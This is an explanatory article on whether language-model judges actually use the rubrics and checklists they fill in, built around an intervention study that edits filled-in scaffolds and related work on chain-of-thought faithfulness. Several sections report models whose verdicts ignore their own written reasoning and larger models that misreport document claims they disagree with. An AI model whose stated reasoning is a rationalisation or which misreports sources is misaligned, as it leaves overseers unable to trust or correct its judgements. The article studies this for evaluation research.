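# Do language models use the rubrics and checklists they fill in, and do these make their judgements more accurate?

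## What is a rubric or checklist scaffold, and what would it mean for a model to use it?

A model judge is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that people use to grade or compare pieces of text, such as student essays, news summaries or another model's answers to medical questions. Many people now give the judge a rubric instead of asking for a grade outright. A rubric is a written set of criteria, sometimes with points or weights, and a checklist is a rubric whose criteria are all yes/no questions. A rubric or checklist is a scaffold when the judge fills it in before giving its verdict, which is the final grade, label or preference.

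A language model can fill in a scaffold and then grade the essay without using what it wrote there, because the essay is still part of its input while it writes the verdict. We therefore need to check whether the verdict depends on the scaffold.

### Where model judges work

Researchers use model judges in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. A program can check the answer to a sum but not a summary or a piece of medical advice. Paying people to read thousands of these is slow and expensive, so a second model reads them instead.

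Universities and exam boards are also trying out models that grade students' work against a rubric. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe a system for pen-and-paper exams. The model receives an image of the student's answer, marks each criterion true or false, and writes a justification for the examiner and feedback for the student. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) covers Estonia's national essay exams and recommends that people stay responsible for the final decision.

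The third use is in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces many answers, each answer receives a score (the reward), and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score the answers, mostly with rubrics of 7 to 20 items written for each prompt. A judge's mistakes can do more damage here than on a benchmark, because the model learns to produce the kinds of answers that the judge wrongly scores highly.

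### How the set-ups differ

A judge can give a mark to one answer at a time (direct scoring) or pick the better of two (pairwise comparison). Comparison avoids the question of what a 4 out of 5 means, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 answers to 4,950 for 100. The order of the two answers can also sway a judge, so in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had their judges assess every pair ten times, five in each order.

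The criteria can come from people, a model or both. Gunjal and colleagues had two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, write most of their criteria from reference answers. A model can easily write a new list for every task, so the items can be very specific. One of Furuhashi and colleagues' example items is whether the response gives Mount Everest's height as 8,849 m, where a general-purpose item might be whether the response is correct.

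Scaffolds also differ in whether the model judges the criteria together or one at a time. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library built to reproduce published checklist methods, can put every question in a single call to the model or make a separate call for each. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses separate calls to guard against the halo effect, in which a good or bad result on one criterion influences the answers on the others.

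The aggregation rule is the stated rule for turning the checklist answers into a verdict on the response being judged. The simplest rule divides the number of yes answers by the number of questions. If the criteria carry weights, the score is the total weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when points are added up this way, a response can miss a critical criterion and make up the points on easier ones.

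Either a program or the model itself can apply the rule for combining the criteria into a score. Gunjal and colleagues tried both. In explicit aggregation, the judge answers each criterion separately and a formula combines the answers. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, without stating a sum. The score depends on the ticks by construction when a program adds them up, as in Schaus and Ronval's exam system, but nothing in the set-up forces a verdict written by the model to follow from them.

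### From G-Eval to checklists

Rubrics are much older than language models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces them to educational measurement and takes from that field the distinction between holistic rubrics, which yield one overall judgement, and analytic rubrics, which score each quality separately. The paper adds "atomic" rubrics, in which each criterion is a single yes/no question. Since 2023, model judges have moved roughly from holistic to analytic to atomic rubrics.

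*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and influential method, developed at Microsoft. People write a description of the task and a definition of the quality they care about, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The model then writes its own evaluation steps, which tell it to read the article, compare the summary with it and assign a score. These steps go back into the prompt with the summary, and the model fills in a form with a number. Models tend to give the same whole number repeatedly, which leaves many texts tied, so G-Eval averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model assigns 60% to a 3 and 40% to a 4, the score is 3.4. The evaluation steps are instructions rather than boxes to tick, and the model enters only the score on the form.

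*CheckEval* (2024) replaces the single rating with a checklist of yes/no questions. Lee, Kim and colleagues argue that a word like "fluency" covers too many things for one rating, so different judges rate the same text differently. In their method, people split fluency into parts such as grammar and readability, with yes/no questions for each part ("Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?"). GPT-4o adds variants and more detailed questions, and a filtering step removes duplicates and irrelevant questions. The judge answers the remaining questions, and the score is the share of yes answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

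TICK (Cook and colleagues, 2024) has the model write the checklist. According to Zhou and Tan, the model turns the user's instruction directly into yes/no questions, without a reference answer. Furuhashi and colleagues report that the original prompt limits the list to between two and eight items. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) highlights that models can also use such a list to improve their own answers.

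Lee and colleagues used a checklist because they wanted clearer criteria and steadier scores, reasoning that a yes/no question leaves a judge less room to vary than a five-point scale does. They also reported closer agreement with human raters. A more ambitious aim is to leave a record that people can dispute item by item, which they can't do with a bare 3 out of 5. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking the Chain* that practitioners expect that if a doctor corrects one item on a diagnostic checklist, or a teacher changes one rubric score, the final decision will change to fit.

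### HealthBench, a current example

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a benchmark of 5,000 realistic health conversations with members of the public or health professionals. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, each worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A response earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many.

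The judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It decides whether the response meets each criterion; the points for the criteria met are then added up and divided by the largest total that the positive criteria allow. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through a response about a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure keeps falling after a joint bleed. Four criteria apply:

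- telling the user within the first two sentences to call for help (+10)
- failing to direct the user to emergency help (−10)
- mentioning fluid resuscitation (+7)
- giving a specific dose of clotting factor (+8)

The response mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never told the user to call for help. It therefore scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25. The scoring rule that Ravichandran and colleagues describe raises this to 0.

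Researchers can use a companion dataset to check whether the judge and doctors agree on which criteria a response meets. It contains 60,896 physician judgements, each on whether a response met a consensus criterion, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). The benchmark is still in use. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 of its questions into Google and had GPT-4.1 grade the AI-written overviews that appear above the search results.

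### Three claims about one checklist

Suppose a model judge marks a pupil's answer to "Why do we have seasons?" The checklist has four items, and each yes is worth one mark.

1. Does the answer mention the tilt of Earth's axis?
2. Does it explain that each hemisphere leans towards the sun for part of the year?
3. Does it explain that sunlight strikes the ground more steeply in summer?
4. Does it avoid the mistake of saying that summer comes when Earth is nearest the sun?

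The pupil has covered everything except the angle of the sunlight, so the right mark is 3. The model writes both the ticks and the mark.

This judge is self-consistent if its mark matches its ticks, which anyone can check by adding them up. It causally relies on the ticks if the mark depends on them. A matching total doesn't show this, so someone has to change a tick, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the mark changes as it should. Whether the mark is right is a separate question, which has to be checked against a standard outside the model, such as a careful teacher's mark.

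Here are four imaginary judges, all marking the same answer. The edit changes the tick on item 1 from yes to no.

| Judge | Items ticked yes | Mark the ticks imply | Mark given | Mark after the edit | Matches? | Depends? | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | yes | no | no |
| B | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | no | yes | no |
| C | 1, 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | no | no | yes |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | yes | yes | no |

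Judge A bases its mark on the pupil's confident prose and chooses ticks to fit that mark. Judge B computes its mark from the ticks but always subtracts one. If an experimenter edits the ticks, B will fail a test that requires the exact mark but pass one that requires only a change of the right size. Judge C assesses the science correctly from the pupil's text alone and fills in the form carelessly. Judge D wrongly ticks item 3 and then adds up the ticks correctly.

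A and D hand in identical forms before the edit. This is why Somov and colleagues argue that self-consistency does not establish causal reliance, because a model can take a shortcut from the input and still reach the verdict its scaffold implies. Judge C is the only one of the four with the right mark, but a teacher who corrected its ticks would not change that mark. Someone who wants accurate grades might prefer C, while someone who wants to control the grades by editing the form needs D, preferably with more accurate ticks.

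If a program did the addition, B's arithmetic would be correct and A's mark would respond to the edit. But a model could still choose its ticks to suit an overall grade. Similarly, a judge's rationale, the reasons it writes for its verdict or for its answer on a criterion, could be a rationalisation, which fits the verdict but did not produce it.

### Measures of agreement

Most studies use human raters as the outside standard and report human agreement, meaning how closely a judge's verdicts match theirs. The usual statistics only compare one set of verdicts with another, so they can't show that a verdict depends on the ticks unless researchers also edit the ticks.

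Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference label. Random guessing gets about 50% on pairwise comparisons. Ties need a scoring rule, and Furuhashi and colleagues count a tied vote as half a correct answer.

When the verdicts are scores, researchers often care more about the order than about the exact numbers. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, compares how the judge and the human raters order each pair of texts. It is the number of pairs they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four essays make six pairs, so if judge and teacher agree on five and disagree on one, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Judge B's habit of taking off one mark would not change its tau, because the order stays the same. Tied scores complicate the calculation, and Liu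 and colleagues warn that a judge with many ties can get a misleadingly high tau. Spearman's correlation, which many of the same papers report, also compares rankings and has the same range.

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two judges each pass 90% of essays. If they chose which essays to pass at random, they would disagree on about 18% of them, so an actual disagreement of 9% is only half of what chance would produce. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, here 1 − 9/18, or 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative value. On a five-point scale, alpha can count a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5, and it works with any number of raters.

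That makes alpha suitable for measuring both human agreement and inter-judge agreement, which is how closely several model judges match one another. Judges can agree closely and still all be wrong, for example if they all score long answers too highly.

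## If someone edits the checklist a model has filled in, does the model change its verdict?

Models often change their verdict when someone edits their checklist, but how often depends heavily on the model and the task. In March 2026 Somov and colleagues had openly available models fill in a scaffold, such as a checklist, and give a verdict, then changed the scaffold and asked for the verdict again. Their fullest results cover twelve models. On a chemistry-grading task, the average model gave the grade its checklist implied in 63% of cases, but did so both before and after the edit in only 46%.

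### Why the test needs a fixed rule

Researchers had already tried similar edits on chain of thought, the free-form reasoning a model writes out before its answer. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises two experiments from 2023. Lanham and colleagues corrupted the reasoning and found that on many tasks the models' conclusions did not depend on it. Gao added a number between −3 and +3 to one step of a worked arithmetic problem, and some GPT models still reached the correct answer.

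Results like these are hard to score when the reasoning is free-form, because it contains restatements, self-corrections and irrelevant remarks. If someone changes a sentence and the model gives the same answer, that may be the right response to the edit.

Somov and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule determines the verdict from the scaffold. For example, if the grade is the number of items ticked, removing a tick lowers the correct grade by one, regardless of anyone's opinion of the student's chemistry. Each edit therefore has one correct response, which a program can check for.

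The design borrows the idea of a mediator, something through which a cause has its effect, from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. If the checklist fully mediates the grade, the student's answer affects the grade only through the ticks, so anyone who sets the ticks by hand also sets the grade. If the answer also affects the grade by another route, the grade may stay the same when the ticks change.

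### The four tasks

| Task and dataset | What the model reads | What it fills in | What fixes the verdict | The edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading (RiceChem) | An exam question and a student's answer | A checklist of 6 to 8 items | The number of items ticked | Flip one or more ticks |
| Fact-checking (AVeriTeC) | A claim, with questions and explanations | Yes/no answers to 1 to 7 questions | A fixed mapping from the answers to "supported" or "refuted" | Flip one or more answers |
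| Table claims (TabFact) | A statement and a table | A formal query that tests the statement | The result of running the query | Swap a column or an operator |
| Code traces (CRUXEval) | A short Python function and an input | A line-by-line record of the variables | The return value that follows from the record | Change a recorded value |

Of the four tasks, only chemistry grading and fact-checking use checklists. The other two use different structures for the same purpose, and they show what happens when a model can easily get the answer from the input without using the structure.

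For a table claim such as "exactly three teams won more than ten games", a query might select the rows with more than ten wins, count them and compare the count with three. Changing "more than" to "less than" should flip the result. In one of the code examples, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the sum. For an input of 3, the trace records the intermediate value 4 and the function returns 8. If an experimenter changes the 4 to a 7, the trace now implies a result of 14.

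One weakness of the fact-checking task is that its prompt instructs the model to base the verdict on the filled-in checklist but doesn't specify how to combine the answers. A yes to "Did the minister resign?" supports one claim and refutes another, and the prompt has no rule for answers that conflict. A model could therefore read every answer and still combine them differently from the experimenters' program. The chemistry prompt is clearer because it defines the grade as the number of items marked true, although it also describes the checklist as having weights.

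### Correcting a scaffold and altering one

Somov and colleagues made two kinds of edit. A *correction* replaces a scaffold that the model filled in wrongly with the right version from the dataset. A teacher or doctor would want to make this kind of edit. A *counterfactual* edit introduces an error into a scaffold that the model filled in correctly. Nobody would do this in practice, but it is a good way to test whether the verdict depends on the scaffold.

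One of their chemistry examples shows a counterfactual edit from start to finish. The exam question gives the energies needed to remove the third, fourth and fifth electrons from a silicon atom: 3,231, 4,356 and 16,091 kJ/mol. It asks why each removal takes more energy than the one before, and what explains the relative sizes of the values. The student explains, among other things, that the fifth electron comes from an inner shell, closer to the nucleus.

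The checklist has eight items, but an answer can meet at most seven, because one item is for correctly explaining how potential energy relates to ionisation energy and another is for explaining it only partially. Qwen 3 8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, ticked every item except "partially explains". Its seven ticks matched the dataset's own marking, and it gave a grade of 7.

The experimenters then removed only the tick from "correctly explains", which left six ticks, and asked the model again. The model gave a grade of 6, so it passed.

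When asked again, the model received the original question and the student's answer, followed by the edited checklist, formatted as the start of the model's own reply. The reply stopped where the grade belonged, leaving the model to supply the number. The prompt did not include the old grade, so a model that answers 7 is not copying its previous answer. It has either miscounted or drawn on the question and the student's text.

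This format also gives the models no way to object. A counterfactual edit makes the checklist wrong about the student's work, so a grade that follows it is also wrong. A human assistant given such a form might reasonably point out the error, but the models could only follow the edit or fail to. The format therefore isolates causal reliance on the checklist well, but it is a poor test of good judgement.

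In one code example, a function converts text to capitals and adds an exclamation mark. For the input "hi", the model's trace leaves out the capitals, and the model answers "hi!". The experimenters then correct the trace by putting in "HI". A model that relies on the trace should now answer "HI!", which is also the right answer.

### How the study scores a model

Call the rule C, the model's own scaffold m and its verdict y. Call the edited scaffold m\* and the verdict after the edit y\*. C(m) is then the verdict that the model's scaffold implies. Over N cases, the two main measures are:

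F_ID = (1/N) × Σ 1[C(m) = y]

F_Strong = (1/N) × Σ 1[C(m) = y and C(m\*) = y\*]

The expression 1[...] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so each formula gives a share of cases. F_ID, or self-consistency, is the share in which the verdict matches the model's own scaffold. F_Strong, or strong faithfulness, is the share in which the verdict matches the scaffold both before and after the edit. Somov and colleagues focus on F_ID − F_Strong, the share in which the verdict matches the original scaffold but not the edited one.

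Strong faithfulness requires the exact verdict that the scaffold implies, so a judge can fail this test even if it relies on the scaffold. This can happen when the judge applies the rule badly, like the imaginary Judge B, which tends to take off one mark.

### The results on the two checklist tasks

The twelve models come from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families. Each model's name includes its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the model's own scaffold, the edited scaffold, and both.

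| Model | Chemistry: own | Chemistry: edited | Chemistry: both | Fact-checking: own | Fact-checking: edited | Fact-checking: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 44 | 26 | 17 | 77 | 73 | 60 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58 | 36 | 22 | 72 | 50 | 41 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 43 | 40 | 25 | 85 | 85 | 75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 21 | 5 | 13 | 11 | 8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 92 | 74 | 68 | 84 | 78 | 65 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 76 | 72 | 55 | 87 | 83 | 76 |
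| Qwen 3 8B | 63 | 71 | 52 | 72 | 41 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 28 | 27 | 51 | 31 | 26 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 82 | 77 | 67 | 86 | 57 | 46 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 85 | 86 | 75 | 85 | 60 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 77 | 64 | 81 | 74 | 59 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 83 | 83 | 70 | 45 | 12 | 10 |

In chemistry, self-consistency averages 63.3% and strong faithfulness averages 45.6%, a gap of about 18 points. In fact-checking, the averages are 69.8% and 45.6%, a gap of about 24 points. The gap is also about 24 points on code traces, but only about 7 points on table claims.

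Individual models differ widely from these averages. Qwen 3 32B gave the right grade both before and after the edit in 75% of chemistry cases, while Llama 3.2 3B did so in 5%. Larger models generally do better at chemistry, but Qwen 3 4B almost matches the 235B version, and Qwen 3 8B does worse than either. On fact-checking, Falcon 3 7B was right both times in 76% of cases, and the far larger Qwen 3 235B in 10%.

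That last result needs careful reading. Qwen 3 235B's verdicts matched even its own, unedited checklist in only 45% of cases, while a coin toss between the two possible verdicts would match about half the time. Its verdicts were correct in only 40% of cases. A failure to respond to edits cannot explain a poor match with an unedited checklist. The unstated rule and answers that the study's simple text-matching could not read may both have contributed.

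Somov and colleagues also report a different set of fact-checking results for the eight smallest models, in which the average gap is 48 points, compared with 20 for the same models in the table above. For Qwen 3 1.7B, strong faithfulness is 21% in one set and 60% in the other. The paper's headline claim, that models fail to update their predictions in up to 60% of cases, fits the set with the larger gaps. The chemistry figures for these eight models barely differ between the two sets, so they are more reliable evidence of how models treat an edited checklist.

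### How much of the gap is ignored edits?

The gap between self-consistency and strong faithfulness is weaker evidence that models ignore edits than it seems. A model that always bases its grade on the ticks but miscounts one time in ten, at random, would have a self-consistency of 90%. To score on strong faithfulness, it has to count correctly both before and after the edit, which it would do 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. That leaves a gap of 9 points, even though the model never ignored an edit. Strong faithfulness can't exceed self-consistency by definition, so such counting errors always push it below self-consistency, never above.

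It is fairer to compare the "own" and "edited" columns. In chemistry, the average match falls from 63% with the model's own checklist to 58% with the edited one. That is a drop of about 6 points before rounding, compared with 18 points on the published measure. Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 235B follow an edited checklist as often as their own, and Llama 3.1 70B follows it slightly more often. For these three models, the totals show little sign that the student's text leads the model to give a grade that disagrees with the ticks. Their failures look more like trouble with counting, which Somov and colleagues tested directly by having a tool do the sum.

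Gemma 2 2B's match drops more, from 58% to 36%. The average drop is also larger in fact-checking, from 70% to 55%. A model may already lean towards one verdict on the claims in that task, and Somov and colleagues suggest that models tend not to revise a verdict once they have reached it.

The small gap on table claims is not good news either, because some models had little consistency to lose. Before the edit, Gemma 2 2B's verdict matched its own query in only 4% of cases, and Qwen 3 4B's in 29%. A true/false answer should match by luck about half the time, so many of these queries were probably malformed and implied no verdict. Qwen 3 4B's match rate rose to 59% after the edit, which supports that explanation, since the dataset's own well-formed queries had perhaps replaced some of the model's. The largest model's verdict matched more often, in 66% of cases before the edit and 77% after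 it.

### Why larger models follow checklists but not code traces

On code traces, Qwen 3 235B's answer matched its own trace in about 74% of cases, but matched an edited trace in 16%. For the much smaller Qwen 3 8B, the rate fell from 55% to 35%. The Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were also less likely to follow an edited trace than the smaller Llama and Falcon models.

Somov and colleagues' explanation is that capable models work out the answer directly from the code. In the example with the altered 7, the prompt still contains the function, which still returns 8. A strong model can work through a four-line function and reach the correct answer without the trace, which a weak model may need. The models' accuracy on the same task fits this explanation, rising from 26% for Qwen 3 1.7B to 71% for Qwen 3 235B.

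A chemistry answer offers no comparable shortcut. The student's text doesn't contain a number for the model to work out, and the prompt defines the grade as the number of ticks. Greater ability mostly helps a model count the ticks, so larger models look more faithful. On code, greater ability also helps a model reach a verdict without the checklist. This may be why strong faithfulness has no simple relationship with model size. It also means that good results on a rubric with an unfamiliar scoring rule may not carry over to one where the model can guess the verdict from the input.

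Models can bypass their own written work, and familiar arithmetic shows this especially clearly. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (October 2026), Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original study, reused its editing protocol. They trained four small models (Gemma 2 2B, Falcon 3 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B) to write out a calculation as a graph, meaning a list of quantities and operations that a program can run to get the answer. The model then had to state its own answer.

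In one test, Senatorov and colleagues took well-known school maths problems and redefined plus, minus, times and divide in the prompt. Running Qwen 3 4B's graphs gave the right answer under the new definitions in 44% of cases, but the model's stated answers were right in only 0.2%. The stated answers matched the solutions to the original problems in 42% of cases. The model often wrote a correct calculation and then gave the answer to the original problem, apparently from memory. Strong faithfulness on this test was zero for all four trained models, even though the final stage of training had rewarded agreement between the graph and the stated answer.

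The same models did better on procedurally generated arithmetic problems, where memory helped less. Strong faithfulness averaged 2% when the models had only a couple of examples to imitate and 48% after the full training.

### Models follow errors more readily than corrections

Somov and colleagues found that models are "often easier to disrupt than to correct". When they plotted each model's response to corrections against its response to counterfactual edits, which introduce errors, many of the points showed a stronger response to the counterfactual edits. This is surprising because a corrected scaffold agrees with the input, so one might expect a model to accept it more readily.

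The pattern is most consistent in chemistry. The two responses are closest to equal in fact-checking, and on table claims the results differ by model, with large gaps in both directions. The Falcon models consistently follow errors more across the tasks, including fact-checking. The Qwen models vary widely, and for the Llama models the stronger response depends on the dataset. The plots leave out any model with fewer than ten cases of either kind.

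This result is awkward for anyone who wants to supervise a model judge. A teacher who fixes a mistake in a filled-in rubric is making a correction, so overall figures that mix the two kinds of edit may make the judge look easier to correct than it is.

The study doesn't isolate a cause. The model's misreading of the student's answer can't be the only thing pulling the grade back towards its old value, because the answer has that effect after a counterfactual edit too.

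Part of the difference may arise because a correction is possible only where the model got the scaffold wrong, and those are likely to be the harder inputs. The size of the change may also matter, since the counterfactual edit in the chemistry example flips a single tick, while a correction replaces the whole checklist with the right one and can change several. If the grade depends partly on the ticks and partly on a general impression of the answer, it is more likely to miss the exact total when more ticks change. Comparing the two edits on inputs of similar difficulty, with the same number of changes, would test both explanations.

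Accuracy scores can show a similar asymmetry for a different reason. *REC-CBM* (2026) describes a grader that first predicts a result for each rubric item and then computes the grade from those predictions. Replacing the predictions it was most confident in with wrong ones lowered its accuracy by 30 to 45 points on every dataset at the largest number of replacements, while replacing them with correct ones left accuracy the same or slightly higher. The grader used the corrected results to compute the grade, but most of its confident predictions were probably already right, so there was little to correct. Somov and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring whether the verdict matches the edited scaffold, which they can determine even when the edit makes the grade worse.

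### What about stronger models, and models that reason first?

This test requires inserting text into the model's reply, so Somov and colleagues used open models. It also requires data that come with a correct scaffold. To keep the comparison with other model families fair, they switched off the Qwen 3 models' reasoning mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Many current judges do reason first, and they might detect that a tick has changed and count again, or reread the student's answer and reject the edit.

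The closest evidence comes from experiments on free-form reasoning. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested twelve open reasoning models on 7,186 problems. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed line of reasoning, and the experimenters placed it at the start of the tested model's own thinking. These models could continue reasoning before they answered, unlike those in the checklist study.

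To pass, a model had to meet two conditions. First, the flawed reasoning had to affect either the later reasoning or the answer. Second, the model's output had to be coherent, both with and without the inserted text, so if the model changed its position partway through, it had to identify what was wrong with the earlier step. The models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly by breaking the second condition, for instance by accepting the flawed reasoning and then giving an answer that contradicted it without explanation.

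The differences between tasks resemble those in the scaffold study. Code had the lowest pass rate, 24%, followed by maths at 28%, while legal questions reached 70%. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to repair an error somewhere to finish a maths or code problem, and that it often doesn't mention the repair. Legal arguments can take more than one defensible path.

Model size again had no consistent effect. Qwen 3's overall pass rate rose from 42% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 32 billion, but its pass rate on code rose only from 21% to 25%. Among OpenAI's open models, the pass rate fell from 32% for gpt-oss-20b to 28% for gpt-oss-120b. Reasoning before the answer does not guarantee that the answer will follow from the written reasoning. But inserting a whole argument for a wrong answer is a much larger intervention than changing a tick on a checklist, and these pass rates can't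 replace the missing figures on checklists.

Closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, are harder to test. According to Han and colleagues, such services often check that the reasoning has not been altered, for example with a digital signature. The researchers tried presenting the flawed reasoning over several rounds of conversation instead, but the models often mistook it for something the user had written. If a model rejects an argument it attributes to the user, that doesn't show that it would ignore its own checklist.

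*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran a related test on some stronger models, which had to rely on text that contradicted their beliefs. The models were asked to summarise 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair used the same template and were presented as the findings of a large research study, but one made a claim that the models would accept and the other made a conflicting claim. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, and the models could add a separate disclaimer.

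Larger models were more likely to misreport the conflicting claim when they summarised a document. The gap in faithfulness between the two versions was 7 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26 points for Llama 3.1 70B. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 32 points, and reported the conflicting claim faithfully 67% of the time. Asking Llama 3.1 70B to reason step by step before summarising widened its gap to 41 points.

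Training seems to matter as well as size. In models that Zahraei and colleagues could test at successive stages of training, the gap grew most when developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the models summarised directly, there was almost no gap on political, moral and historical questions where they had no confident view. If edited checklists work the same way, a strong judge would keep its verdict after an edit mainly when it is confident that the new tick is wrong. That would help when the edit is careless, but it would also prevent a teacher from correcting the judge's confident mistakes.

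## Why do models ignore such edits, and what makes them comply?

A model may keep its verdict after someone edits its checklist because it miscounts the ticks, works out the verdict from the original text, or treats the edit as a mistake. Follow-up experiments by Somov and colleagues suggest that the main cause is miscounting in chemistry grading, working out the verdict directly in code tasks, and, for some larger models, relying on the original evidence over the edited checklist in fact-checking. When a program computes the verdict from the checklist, the verdict follows the checklist but is no more accurate.

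### Three explanations

In the earlier example of the pupil's answer about the seasons, a judge correctly ticks three of the four items and gives 3 marks. A teacher then removes the tick for mentioning the tilt of Earth's axis, and the judge still gives 3. It may have miscounted the two remaining ticks. It may have marked the pupil's text directly, without using the ticks. Or it may have found the tilt in the pupil's text and treated the missing tick as a mistake.

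Each explanation predicts something different. A judge that counts badly should also make mistakes with its own, unedited checklist. A judge that solves the task directly should ignore edits mostly when the answer is easy to find from the input. A judge that treats edits as mistakes should follow an edit that corrects the checklist, and so agrees with the input, more readily than one that introduces an error. It should also follow both kinds of edit once the prompt instructs it to give the checklist priority.

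In chemistry, models tended to follow errors more readily than corrections. We would expect the opposite if they were rejecting edits that contradict the student's answer. There is also little sign that they can easily work out the grade without the checklist. When Somov and colleagues removed it, eleven models gave the right chemistry grade only 27% of the time on average. The same models reached the right fact-checking verdict 82% of the time without a checklist, so it is much more plausible there that models ignore edits because they solve the task directly.

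### When a program computes the verdict

Somov and colleagues gave the model a tool, a program it can call while writing its reply, so that the model doesn't have to do the counting. In chemistry, the model fills in the checklist and sends the program a list of trues and falses. The program counts the trues, and its answer is the verdict. After an edit, the model passes if the list it sends matches the edited checklist.

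Across eight models and the four tasks, the gap between self-consistency and strong faithfulness fell below 3 points in most cases. The clearest exceptions were small models on chemistry, where the gap was still 26 points for Gemma 2 2B and 18 for Falcon 3 3B. Somov and colleagues suggest that these models had trouble writing the list in the required form.

This shows that most of the models can copy a checklist, which they could do without reading the student's work. The model's own view of that work can no longer affect the grade, so the test can't show whether that view depends on the ticks.

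Using the tool doesn't show why the gap existed, because it removes both the model's counting errors and its chance to replace the total with a verdict worked out from the text. On most tasks, Somov and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as a sign that models had struggled to apply the rule, but on code traces they interpret it as a sign that capable models had bypassed the trace. One way to separate these explanations would be to show a model only the filled-in checklist, without the student's answer, and ask for the grade. Any remaining errors would then be errors in applying the rule.

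The size of the improvement on fact-checking is also uncertain, because Somov and colleagues give conflicting figures for the gap without the tool. For Qwen 3 8B, they give 63 points when they discuss the tool but 41 in their main results. For Qwen 3 1.7B, the figures are 62 and 17. A small gap with the tool can also be misleading, because a model that never sends a usable list fails both before and after the edit and so shows no gap. With the tool, Llama 3.2 3B's verdicts were right in only 9% of fact-checking cases and 1% of table claims. Guessing between the two possible verdicts would do far better, so most of its calls probably returned no verdict.

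Accuracy did not improve overall:

| Task | Average accuracy, model gives the verdict | Average accuracy, program computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 28% | 29% |
| Fact-checking | 59% | 50% |
| Table claims | 49% | 28% |
| Code traces | 40% | 30% |

The program can only be as accurate as what the model wrote in the scaffold. On three tasks, the models' own verdicts were right more often than the verdicts computed from their scaffolds. Some of this difference comes from badly formed calls, but it also suggests that the models were getting useful information directly from the input. In chemistry, where they seem unable to do this, the two kinds of verdict are almost equally accurate.

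A more elaborate formula is unlikely to recover the lost accuracy. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) tested different ways for a program to combine the same answers on the criteria. One version weighted each criterion by an importance score from 1 to 5, and others used a different weighting scheme or grouped the criteria into a hierarchy. Neither the hierarchy nor the alternative weights gave a consistent improvement.

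If the grade must follow the form, a program can still calculate it from the ticks. The program can read them directly from the form, which avoids the copying step that Gemma 2 2B failed at. The judge's accuracy then depends on whether its ticks are correct.

### Telling the model to trust the checklist

The standard prompt in these experiments didn't mention that anyone might edit the checklist, so the model had no instruction about whether to follow the ticks or the student's answer when they conflicted. Somov and colleagues tried two stronger versions. In one, they warned the model that the checklist might have changed and told it to put the checklist first if it conflicted with the original text. In the other, they told the model to treat the checklist as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", even against common sense, and that only compliance with it counted.

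The table shows how often the verdict matched the checklist both before and after the edit, as a percentage.

| Model | Chemistry: standard prompt | Chemistry: strongest prompt | Fact-checking: standard prompt | Fact-checking: strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 52 | 63 | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 67 | 68 | 46 | 65 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 75 | 70 | 50 | 76 |
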